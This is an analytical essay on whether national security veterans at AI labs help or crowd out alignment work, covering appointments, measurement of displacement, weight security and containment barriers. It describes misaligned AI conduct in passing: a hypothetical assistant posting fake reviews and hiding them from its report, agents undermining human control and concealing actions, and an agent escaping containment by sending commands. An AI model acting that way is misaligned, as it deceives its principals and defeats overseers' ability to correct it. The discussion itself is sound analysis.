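# Whether National Security Veterans Strengthen or Crowd Out Alignment Work at AI Labs

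## Who the security veterans are and what is disputed

Since 2024, frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have given senior posts to national security veterans. The term covers people who have held a substantial post in the military, intelligence, defence, law-enforcement counterintelligence or White House security policy. The best-known case is Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Until early 2024 he led both the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for intercepting foreign communications, and US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks. On 13 June 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, appointed him to its board of directors and to the board's new Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee makes recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions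 for all its projects.

Supporters of the appointment saw it as a remedy for weak security. OpenAI said it had to protect its training supercomputers, its customers' data and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from increasingly sophisticated attacks. Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* quoted Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, calling Nakasone a "huge get". Warner praised Nakasone's knowledge of cybersecurity and his "very realistic eye" for the challenge from China.

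Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, took the same news as proof that nobody should trust the company. He called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision to put a former NSA director*). Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of US military spending, also complained about the revolving door between intelligence agencies and technology firms, and pointed out that OpenAI had earlier that year removed language from its website that barred military uses of its technology.

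Warner was concerned about hackers and China, Snowden presumably about surveillance, and Responsible Statecraft about military contracts, not about whether AI systems do what their makers intend. The complaint closest to the present dispute came from former senior employees whom Axios mentioned at the end of its report. One of them, Jan Leike, had helped lead OpenAI's long-term safety work and accused the company of putting speed before safety. Roytburg described the new committee as the replacement for a safety team that OpenAI had disbanded after several of its leaders quit. The committee is only loosely a replacement, because a board committee reviews and recommends, while the team did research.

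### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Misalignment occurs when the system pursues something else, which can happen without an attacker. Misuse is a person's use of an AI system to cause harm, for instance by writing malicious code or preparing an attack with a pathogen.

Suppose a hotel owner has an AI assistant that handles email and bookings. A swindler breaks into the account and has the assistant ask past guests to resend their card numbers. This is misuse, because the harm comes from the person directing the assistant. Now suppose nobody breaks in, and the owner asks the assistant to raise the hotel's score on a review site. The assistant posts forty fake reviews, because that raises the score fastest, and leaves them out of its weekly report. This is misalignment, because the assistant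 pursued a higher score when the owner wanted happier guests. A better password would have stopped the swindler but would not have prevented the fake reviews.

The hotel owner can still switch the assistant off, whereas loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which they reward the behaviour they want and the system adjusts itself to collect more reward. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led that work at OpenAI, argued that agents trained this way could acquire goals that merely coincided with reward during training. They might then undermine human control, gather resources and hide what they had done. Christiano thinks the danger would grow sharply if AI systems took over AI research and improved themselves faster than people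 could check the results. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but described both figures as rough personal beliefs that were not based on a model.

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring, so theft can lead to misuse. A career in intelligence or network defence is directly relevant to preventing theft and fairly directly relevant to preventing misuse, but people dispute its relevance to misalignment.

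### What the veterans do

A veteran's influence over alignment work depends more on their job at the lab than on their former rank. These jobs fall into four kinds: protecting the company, overseeing it, shaping its policy and government business, and advising it.

Aristedes Mahairas is OpenAI's global head of corporate security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation into how the labs protect themselves, much of which relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI has also hired from the CIA, and it closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" posts, in which people watch the company's own staff. These posts address insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate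 access steals, leaks or sabotages. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had been applying for jobs. Staff who do this work help decide who may enter a room and who passes vetting. They do not choose research projects, but alignment researchers have to work under their rules.

Directors and trustees hold a different kind of power. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, and governs safety and security practices across the organisation. The committee reviews OpenAI's models and can require fixes or delays before release, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Nakasone's seat on it gives him more direct influence over alignment than any other veteran discussed here, but he is one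 member among several. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, and Quora's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo, is also a member. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Christiano. He also comes from government, where he evaluated frontier models at a Commerce Department centre, some of them for capabilities with security implications, but he does not count as a security veteran here because his career is in alignment research.

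At Anthropic the comparable figure is Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Fontaine is a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of Anthropic's board and advises the company on the benefits and risks of advanced AI. Anthropic said when it announced his appointment that trustees have no financial stake in the company and that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with it. He therefore influences the company indirectly, by helping to pick the directors who supervise its managers. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) put the number of trustees at four and described one of them as the head of a leading national security think tank, which fits Fontaine.

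Three people work on policy and government business. Katrina Mulligan leads national security for OpenAI for Government, the part of the company that serves public agencies. Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan* lists more than 15 years of posts at the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the White House. In UCLA Law's interview *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026), she said she spent her days designing guardrails for the use of OpenAI's technology and negotiating agreements with defence customers. In June 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported that she had four projects under way, with the national laboratories, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the defence industry.

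Mulligan's interview with UCLA Law gives some idea of the concerns that such a job makes prominent. Asked what kept her up at night, she named the sceptics who do not think that AI requires them to work differently. She considered low public trust in AI the biggest problem, and wanted government to build confidence that agencies could use the technology safely. An alignment researcher might well have named loss of control. But one interview is weak evidence of what she argues for inside the company, and a concern for trust can also be a reason to want reliable models.

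Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) described how Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, is trying to bring the company's engineers to Congress, the White House and the Pentagon so that policymakers hear the technical facts and adopt AI sensibly. Baker also said that no large language model was foolproof, including OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reported that she and Mulligan both spoke at a company-wide meeting in February 2026, when OpenAI was in talks with the Pentagon. Baker's counterpart at Anthropic is Tarun Chhabra, whom Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025) introduced as head of national security. People in these posts affect which government customers a lab serves and on what terms.

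Advisers have no vote, and their influence depends on whether decision-makers listen to them. In August 2025 Anthropic set up a council of eleven former senators and senior officials to find high-impact uses of AI in fields such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. Anthropic (2025) said the council would help the United States and its close allies keep "enduring technological advantages". In May 2026 Anthropic added James Baker, who had run the Pentagon's internal think tank, the Office of Net Assessment. Defense One (2026) reported that he would lead analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China.

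The latest arrival is Dan Driscoll, who left as Army Secretary in September 2026 and joined OpenAI two months later. OpenAI said Driscoll would fill a newly created role, advising on how AI can strengthen national security, especially among US allies, and helping its own teams understand what security institutions need. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, quoted Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, who gave a more commercial explanation and saw a continuing effort to strengthen OpenAI's relationship and business with government agencies.

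These names are only part of the group. Jacobin's *OpenAI Is Bleeding Cash. Its Solution?* counted more than a dozen former government insiders with national security experience among OpenAI's hires. The table's starting months for Mulligan and Sasha Baker are less certain than the other dates because they come from Claw Times, a little-known site that drew on Jacobin's investigation.

| Person or body | Post | Start | Former post | Stated remit | Latest confirmation |
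|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristedes Mahairas | OpenAI, global head of corporate security | August 2025 | FBI, nearly 24 years | Corporate security | Constantin, November 2026 |
| Paul Nakasone | OpenAI, director and member of the Safety and Security Committee | June 2024 | Director of the NSA and head of US Cyber Command | Governance of safety and security practices | Board: Constantin, November 2026. Committee: Inside Philanthropy, June 2026 |
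| Richard Fontaine | Anthropic, trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | June 2025 | National Security Council, State Department, Defense Policy Board | Selecting directors, advising on benefits and risks | Jacobin, November 2026, by description |
| Katrina Mulligan | OpenAI, national security lead for OpenAI for Government | February 2024 | Chief of staff to the Army Secretary | Defence agreements and guardrails for use | UCLA Law, March 2026 |
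| Sasha Baker | OpenAI, head of national security policy | August 2024 | Acting under secretary of defense for policy | National security policy, explaining AI to officials | Nextgov, April 2026 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Anthropic, head of national security | By July 2025 | National Security Council coordinator for technology | National security | Aspen Security Forum, July 2025 |
| Advisory council, eleven founding members | Anthropic, outside advisers | August 2025 | Former senators; defence, intelligence, energy and justice officials | Security uses of AI, public partnerships, standards | Constantin, November 2026 |
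| James Baker | Anthropic, strategist-in-residence | May 2026 | Director of the Office of Net Assessment | AI's effect on US institutions, competition with China | Defense One, May 2026 |
| Dan Driscoll | OpenAI, senior counselor for national security modernization | November 2026 | Secretary of the Army | AI for national and cyber security, work with allies | OpenAI, November 2026 |

Chhabra's entry is based on a conference programme well over a year old, so his post may have changed. The remits also differ in a way that matters for the dispute. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust have remits broad enough to include alignment, while those of the council, Driscoll and James Baker concern government uses of AI and competition between countries.

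### The two claims

Some people expect the veterans to strengthen alignment work, and others expect them to crowd it out. Both could be right about different parts of the same company. A lab may also hire veterans because its priorities have already changed, in which case the hires reflect the change rather than cause it.

The argument that security veterans strengthen alignment work begins with the risk of theft by hostile states, which want frontier models. A lab whose weights are stolen loses control over every safeguard it has built around them, and veterans have spent their careers defending networks against these same states. They are also used to assuming that a trusted insider may turn and building checks that work anyway, which alignment needs too. Access limits, activity logs and outside testing can restrain a dishonest employee, and many of the same controls can restrain an AI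 agent with an employee's access. A director who has been responsible for dangerous operations may be readier than a software executive to hold back a release. Officials may also take a warning about loss of control more seriously from a former NSA chief than from an unknown researcher. On this account, money spent on security makes alignment work more valuable because the lab can keep and enforce what its researchers learn.

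Security hires crowd out alignment work if it gets less staff, money, computing power or leadership attention than it would have had without them. The argument that this happens starts from what security careers teach, which is how to counter human opponents such as spies, hackers and rival states. A misaligned system may have nobody behind it, and better security does not show a lab what goals its training has produced. Leaders have limited attention, and a foreign intruder is easier to picture than a flaw in training. If leaders come to believe that the main danger is China getting ahead, they will pursue a capability advantage, meaning more capable AI than China has, as a goal in itself, and will see any alignment measure that delays a release as help to China. Income from government contracts depends on delivery, and secrecy makes it harder for researchers to say openly that a model is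 not ready. Alignment work can be crowded out even if nobody opposes it, for example when security issues fill a safety committee's agenda. If Christiano is right about how near the danger may be, a lab would have little time to notice and change course.

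## What it would mean for security to crowd out alignment

Any claim that security hires have crowded out alignment work depends on an estimate of what alignment work the lab would have done without them, which nobody can observe.

Hiring national security veterans crowds out alignment work if that work gets less of some resource, such as staff, than it would have got without them. The difference is the amount crowded out. If alignment work gets more, the hires have strengthened it, at least in that resource. Staff, money, computing power and leadership attention each need a separate calculation, because a lab can add alignment researchers while cutting their computing power, and there is no agreed rate for converting one into the other.

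Other situations can look much like crowding out from outside. Alignment's share of a safety budget falls whenever another part of the budget grows faster, even if alignment's own funding isn't cut. Alignment work can also shrink for reasons unrelated to the security staff. Managers may move researchers onto products after a rival's launch, or a dispute with the government may take up the chief executive's time. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in April, after the company refused contract language the Pentagon wanted, and that the government put export controls on two of its models in June. If Anthropic's leaders gave alignment less time that spring, those disputes would explain it at least as well as any adviser's influence.

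Selection is harder to tell apart from crowding out, because the hires and the loss do occur together. Suppose a lab's leaders decide in January to shift toward government work. In March they hire a former general to lead it, and in May they move researchers off alignment. The January decision led to both changes, and the alignment team would have shrunk even if they had hired a civilian. But an outsider sees only that the team shrank two months after the general arrived.

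### A worked example

Security hiring crowds out alignment work if it leaves a lab with fewer alignment researchers than it would otherwise have employed. Suppose a lab has 100 safety and security staff, 60 of them on alignment, and hires 40 more people for security. Alignment's share falls from 60% to 43% (60 of 140) whether or not any crowding out has occurred. If the lab would have employed 60 alignment researchers anyway, the hires crowded out nobody. If it had planned to add 15 more and spent the money on security instead, the loss is 15 researchers.

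Now suppose the lab also moves 10 alignment researchers into the new security teams. That leaves alignment with 50 of the 140 people, or 36%, after losing a sixth of its staff. This counts as crowding out if the security build-up caused the move, but not if managers would have sent the same 10 people to a product team anyway. The real loss may also be smaller than 10, because a researcher who joins a security team to build monitoring for disobedient AI agents is still doing work that alignment needs.

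In the last variant, all 60 researchers stay and only leadership time changes. Before the hires, the lab's leaders spent ten hours a month on safety and security, including six on alignment. The new teams bring them incidents, vetting disputes and budget requests, which cut the time for alignment to three hours. If the alignment team makes six large requests a month, such as for more computing power or a delayed release, and each takes an hour to settle, the leaders now settle only three a month, and 18 are waiting after half a year. Security has then crowded out alignment, though the staff list doesn't show it. A competent security chief may instead handle break-ins that the chief executive used to deal with, freeing two hours a month that might go to alignment.

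| Case | Alignment staff | Leaders' hours on alignment, per month | Crowding out | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hires | 60 of 100 (60%) | 6 | – | At best a rough headcount |
| 40 security hires | 60 of 140 (43%) | 6 | None, if alignment would have stayed at 60 | Security job advertisements and staff profiles |
| 40 security hires, 15 planned alignment posts cancelled | 60 of 140 (43%) | 6 | 15 people | The same, and perhaps alignment advertisements that disappear |
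| 40 security hires, 10 researchers reassigned | 50 of 140 (36%) | 6 | 10 people, if the hires are the reason | Changed job titles, resignations, fewer alignment papers some months later |
| 40 security hires, leadership time halved | 60 of 140 (43%) | 3 | 3 hours a month | Almost nothing until someone resigns, leaks or testifies |

Outsiders often lack even the headcount in the first row. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) estimated that frontier companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on "alignment, safety, and security challenges". That figure combines alignment and security researchers, whom a test of crowding out has to count separately.

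### Why a few careers might change a company's attention

Two ideas from organisation theory explain how a handful of hires could affect a large company. William Ocasio's *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997) sets out one of them. Decision-makers can attend to only a few issues at a time, and what a firm does depends on which issues those are. Ocasio argued that the setting in which people work heavily influences which issues get attention. Meetings, reporting lines and regular reports bring some problems to executives, often with a ready-made answer, and keep others from reaching them.

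On this view, a retired general who attends a few board meetings a year may matter less than a security chief who sends the chief executive a list of attempted intrusions every Monday. An intrusion has a date, a log file and a known remedy, while a suspicion that training has given a model the wrong goal may have none of these, so it is harder to put on an agenda. If Ocasio is right, a lab could protect alignment with fairly little effort by giving it a fixed place on the same agenda and making someone responsible for preparing that item.

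Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason put more weight on the person. In *Upper Echelons* (1984), they argued that executives face more information than they can take in and filter it through their experience and values, so a company's choices partly reflect its top managers' backgrounds. They drew on an experiment, published in 1958, in which DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon asked 23 executives from one manufacturer to read the same case study of a steel company and name its most important problem. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17.

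By analogy, someone who has spent thirty years working on hostile states may take a strange login for espionage before wondering whether one of the lab's own AI agents was responsible. The analogy seems a reasonable benchmark, but it doesn't settle the effect on alignment, because the same person may also take the login more seriously than a software executive would. Hambrick and Mason also expected the background of the whole top team to predict a company's choices better than that of the chief executive alone, and one veteran on a board changes the team's background only a little.

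### What a study of military chief executives found

Neither theory gives the size of the effect. *Military CEOs* (Benmelech and Frydman, 2014) estimated it for a related group by comparing companies whose chief executives had served in the military with other companies in the same industries. The full paper appeared in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2015.

The companies whose chief executives had served in the military invested less, spent less on research and development and borrowed slightly less than the others, but did not differ in acquisitions or dividends. Military service was associated with a 70% lower likelihood of corporate fraud than the average for all the chief executives. An MBA had no such association. Companies led by veterans also did better when their industry was in trouble, as measured by the ratio of their market value to their book value.

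People who choose military service may have been more cautious to begin with. Benmelech and Frydman used the draft to account for this. Men born in certain years were much more likely to serve, especially around the Korean War, and a man's year of birth has nothing to do with his temperament. The results for investment, research spending and performance in bad times held up under this method, but they did not list the fraud result among those that did.

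The military draft does not solve the problem that companies choose their own chief executives, and cautious companies may prefer ones who served in the military. Benmelech and Frydman could not compare the same company under both kinds of leader, because companies rarely switched from one kind to the other, so they described their results as an association that was not necessarily causal. They also noted that a company may hire a military chief executive because it wants to cut investment. This matters for the labs because such a hire is both a result of the company's priorities and the means of carrying them out.

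There are good reasons not to apply these figures to the security veterans at frontier labs. A chief executive can cut a budget, while an adviser can only recommend a cut and a director has one vote. Many of the drafted men served for a few years when they were young and then went into business, whereas Nakasone and his peers spent most of their working lives in security. Lower research spending at an ordinary company is also weak evidence of how a lab divides its research between alignment and everything else. If the results did apply, they would support both sides, since supporters could point to the executives' ethics and steadiness in a crisis, and critics could point to the smaller research budgets.

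### How to measure displacement

A study of another argument about AI offers a better model for testing the claim. Some critics say that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts the public from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then reported how much they worried about each kind of risk.

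The headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The design is strong because Hoes and Gilardi measured the concern that was supposed to suffer. Anyone who counts the former officials at a lab and infers that alignment has been crowded out has measured only the supposed cause, as if Hoes and Gilardi had counted headlines about catastrophe without asking people about bias.

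Their result applies less well to labs than their method does. A person can worry about a second thing without worrying less about the first, but an hour of an executive's time or a day on a computing cluster can go to only one use. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the experiment as support for a general rule. It allows that people sometimes set one concern against another, but recommends assuming that claims of distraction are false. That assumption is a sensible starting point for thinking about public opinion, but less so for budgets.

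A lab could run the same kind of experiment on budgets. It could give a briefing on foreign spies to a randomly chosen half of fifty managers, then ask all fifty to each divide 100 units of computing power between alignment, security and products. If the managers who read the briefing gave alignment 20 units on average and the others gave it 26, the briefing would have displaced six units of alignment work. If the extra units for security came out of products instead, alignment would have lost nothing.

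Outsiders can only compare labs with one another. Suppose one lab hires several veterans and its alignment team grows from 60 to 66 over the next year, while a similar lab without such hires grows its team from 60 to 75. The first team grew, but it may have nine fewer researchers than it would have had without the veterans. That estimate assumes the two teams would otherwise have grown at the same rate. This assumption is weak because there are so few frontier labs and they choose when to hire veterans.

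### Why labs hire former officials

If a lab hires officials because its business has already changed, that change may also explain a later decline in alignment work. Gwanhoo Lee gave this kind of commercial explanation for Driscoll's move to OpenAI, and also told Rogelberg that the company was already putting resources into defence, where it saw high demand for AI. In 2024, Responsible Statecraft gave a similar explanation for Nakasone's appointment, citing a Costs of War report that found US military and intelligence contracts with major technology firms between 2019 and 2022 had combined ceilings of at least $53 billion.

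Labs also want protection from the government. The Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社, *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战*, 2026) reported the views of Michelle Nie Duncan, a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security. She thinks the labs know that the Trump administration can hurt their business through procurement, supply-chain designations and export controls, and is willing to. In her view, the labs learned from Anthropic's troubles that good relations with the White House are valuable. Nie Duncan is not entirely an outside observer, since Fontaine, the Anthropic trustee, heads her think tank, but her account is not flattering to the labs.

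Several appointments fit that explanation, including some that went to people who are not security veterans. Anthropic was in disputes with the Pentagon and over export controls when it made Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, its first chief global affairs officer and put him in charge of relations with the US government, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. OpenAI hired Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, to lead a team on frontier AI policy and the company's internal governance. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described the benefit to OpenAI as having someone on its side who knows government.

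Critics suspect that labs also want weaker rules. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted 22 former Biden officials at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic, and argued that such hires help the industry get lax regulation and lucrative contracts. The group campaigns to keep these people out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration. Its count includes people from the Treasury and the Commerce Department, not only security veterans. By the same account, Anthropic spent about $5.1 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, including outside firms, and OpenAI spent about $2.9 million. These sums are small for such companies; Fortune put Anthropic's value at $965 billion. Lobbying and a few dozen salaries are therefore unlikely to leave alignment research short of money. If the hires do crowd it out, they are more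 likely to do so by taking up leaders' attention or through the projects they bring in.

A hire made for a suspect motive can still be good for alignment. When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies were recruiting senior officials to influence regulation. Even if the critics are right about the motive, OpenAI's alignment work may benefit from having an alignment researcher as a director.

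Spying also gives labs a reason to hire national security veterans that has little to do with contracts or regulation. Constantin listed a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room among the incidents that have made Silicon Valley worry about espionage, and noted Anthropic's warning to investors that state-backed actors could pressure its staff after they join. A lab that hires an FBI veteran after finding such a device may not have changed its view of alignment.

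Nie Duncan said that people who want to shape how the world governs AI can often have more influence inside a lab than outside it. Some veterans may therefore have joined because they already cared about the dangers of AI, and a lab that hires them could look more careful afterwards even if their security training was not the reason.

Selection and crowding out can also happen together. Suppose a lab has decided to seek defence contracts whoever runs the effort. Under an ordinary sales chief, it would win one contract and move four alignment researchers onto it. Under a former general, it would win three and move ten. Four of those moves result from the decision to seek contracts and six from hiring the general, so only six count as crowding out. Hiring someone to protect the lab from government action could have the opposite effect. An adviser who heads off a damaging government order may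 save the lab money and months of its leaders' time, although the government may want something in return, and the lab could have to give up some alignment work to provide it.

### Evidence that would favour each claim

The most useful evidence for crowding out would show where the resources went. An internal budget showing that security work used computing power managers had set aside for alignment would be strong evidence, as would a record of leaders postponing alignment decisions because security matters took up the meeting. Accounts from researchers who resign are weaker, since people resign for many reasons, but they are stronger if several people independently describe the same reassignment. A fall in published alignment papers is weaker still, because the lab may have done the same research and kept it secret.

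The best evidence that veterans strengthen alignment work would be decisions that a lab would probably not have made without them. A veteran might press for a delay because a model behaved deceptively in tests, even though no spy or terrorist was involved. The security team might pay for tools that monitor the lab's own AI agents, and give alignment researchers access to the results. Growth in the alignment team would also be evidence, but only if it at least matched what the lab had planned before hiring the veterans. Better locks and stricter vetting would show that the veterans were good at security, which few people doubt, but not that they helped alignment work.

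Selection is a more likely explanation when the change in priorities comes before the appointment. OpenAI removed its bar on military uses before it appointed Nakasone, and the senior staff who thought it was neglecting safety had also left by then, so his appointment cannot have caused either. The same shift at a lab with no security veterans would also make selection more likely. If a veteran leaves and alignment researchers soon get back their computing power and their time with the leadership, that veteran probably mattered. If nothing changes, the cause may be something else, though new meetings and reporting lines can remain after the person who set them up has left.

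## Protecting model weights, and whether it also restrains misaligned systems

The best argument that security veterans help alignment work has three premises: a developer's safeguards no longer apply to stolen weights, people who have faced state spies protect weights better, and barriers that keep intruders out also help contain a misaligned system. The danger of theft would justify hiring veterans even if every model were aligned. But their work addresses misalignment inside the lab only if the barriers also help restrain the lab's own models.

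### What a thief gains

Many of the safeguards that make a commercial model safe to offer are outside the model. Anthropic uses separate AI models to screen customers' questions and Claude's answers and block help with biological weapons, and it runs slower checks for harmful use afterwards. Neither safeguard applies to someone who runs a stolen copy on their own computers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the weapons projects the company worried about would take many exchanges with a model over a long time. A thief could have as many exchanges with a stolen copy as they wanted.

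A stolen copy of a model keeps the behaviors it learned in training, including refusing dangerous requests. But the thief can remove them with further training, probably without much trouble. For example, a lab might spend a year training a model to stop and ask when its instructions don't cover a situation. A thief who finds this slow can train the copy to continue without asking, and the lab can't correct the copy or shut it down. Theft can therefore undo alignment work as well as protections against misuse.

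This premise holds up well, though weights are not the only thing worth stealing. A rival that learns how a lab trains its models can build a comparable one without safeguards. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identified 44 ways to attack this kind of know-how, some of which can be passed on in a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. File security does little to prevent such leaks. Vetting and rules about who may discuss what do more, and they are closer to an intelligence officer's ordinary work.

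### How well the labs say they guard their weights

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, gave the industry a scale for weight security in their 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. They distinguished 38 ways of attacking a lab and estimated which attackers could manage each, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded states, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A lab's rating, from 1 to 5, depends on the strongest attacker it could probably stop.

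A lab at security level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can stop criminal syndicates or insiders, according to a speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes level 5 as security that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber institutions, whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. That standard is only in its first revision. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposed a national effort to reach level 5, which suggests that no one has reached it yet.

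The labs do not publish their levels, as the FAR.AI speaker pointed out, so outsiders have to infer them from what the companies promise. The most detailed promise is Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which took effect in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It reported more than 100 new controls and said that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, within its target of 5 to 10%.

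One of these controls requires employees to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval before they get temporary access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though Anthropic called its limits preliminary. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief with a connection of 100 megabytes a second can copy them in under six hours. At 1 megabyte a second, copying them takes 23 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice.

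ASL-3 covers attacks by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, as well as the untargeted attacks that states launch at many companies at once. It leaves out state programmes that target Anthropic in particular. The standard is part of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). According to the policy's change log, the company narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it took effect. Until then, the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Afterwards it excluded any insider whom a state had compromised or who could get access to systems that process the weights.

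On RAND's scale this looks like roughly level 3 against outsiders and somewhat less against insiders. Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected the model to add little to the harm they could already do. That is reasonable for weapons, since a state with its own weapons laboratories needs little help from Claude. It is less convincing if the state wants the model to speed up its own AI research. The exclusions covered foreign intelligence services and the insiders they recruit, who are the opponents a former spy or FBI agent knows best, so Anthropic's published standard did not promise the protection for which veterans would be most useful. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, adding roadmaps with safety goals and reports that estimate the risk from all its released models.

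Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the sharpest criticism of the standard in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He argued that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies, and that this had to include any spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Copies of Claude run in those companies' data centres, where an executive could get a team physical access to the machines.

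Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, thought the scenario was far-fetched and that the standard did not cover it, because people at a partner company with access to the systems counted as insiders. Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people as insiders, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that one of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year, and he had long thought Anthropic's security promises too ambitious. The dispute is mostly about wording, but nobody outside the company can check whether it has met a security standard that does not make clear who counts as an insider.

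### What changed after the security hires

The labs have tightened their security. Constantin, summarising the *Financial Times* investigation, reported that OpenAI keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Anthropic described strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

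Nobody has publicly tied any of these measures to a particular veteran. Constantin mentioned Mahairas and Nakasone in the same passage as OpenAI's meeting rooms, but did not say that either had ordered the arrangement. Constantin named no security veteran in connection with Meta.

The timing at Anthropic suggests that its best-known national security appointees don't deserve the credit for its security controls. In October 2024 the company published plans for two-person approval, a programme against insider threats, searches of its offices for listening devices, and decoy weights to catch intruders. Fontaine and the advisory council, which includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, did not arrive until the summer of 2025. Less prominent recruits from intelligence may have designed or improved the controls.

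OpenAI's record is also hard to interpret. It appointed Nakasone partly for his knowledge of cybersecurity but has not said what he has advised. A lab may not know whether it has kept out a foreign intelligence service, so counting known thefts would not show whether its security had improved. A fairer test would be to have outside specialists try to breach the lab's security before and after a new security chief arrives, and compare how far they get.

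Experience probably still helps. Someone who has investigated foreign agents will know how they approach a lonely engineer or create a fake job applicant, and few software managers do. But experience doesn't guarantee security, since Snowden took secrets from the NSA even though it employed some of the world's best network security specialists.

### Which barriers also work from the inside

The barriers that veterans know best differ greatly in what they can do about a misaligned system.

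| Barrier | Effect on a human thief | Effect on a misaligned AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | May expose a false identity or a hidden loyalty | None |
| Restricted offices | Keeps outsiders away from screens and conversations | None |
| Two-person approval for access to weights | Forces the thief to deceive or recruit a second person | Stops an agent that controls only one employee's account |
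| Limits on outgoing data | Makes a large file slow to copy | Slows an agent that tries to copy a model, but hardly affects one that sends commands |
| Isolated computers for testing | Confines a break-in to one part of the network | Holds the agent until it finds a flaw |
| Monitoring of networks and accounts | Reveals unusual access | Reveals it too, if responders realise what they are seeing |
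| Monitoring of a model's written reasoning | None | May reveal a plan before the agent acts |

The limit on outgoing data can work against theft but fail against misalignment. An agent can try to break into another company's servers without moving its weights, because it only needs to send commands. Even at 1 megabyte per second, it could send 10,000 one-kilobyte commands in ten seconds.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view at RAND in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a year before the incident that tested these barriers. They thought ordinary cybersecurity, such as firewalls and malware detection, was essential for containing an AI system that had escaped control, but might not be enough. Containment could fail altogether if the system had gained enough resources before anyone noticed, and they thought better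 containment would require advances in technical AI safety.

### The Hugging Face break-in

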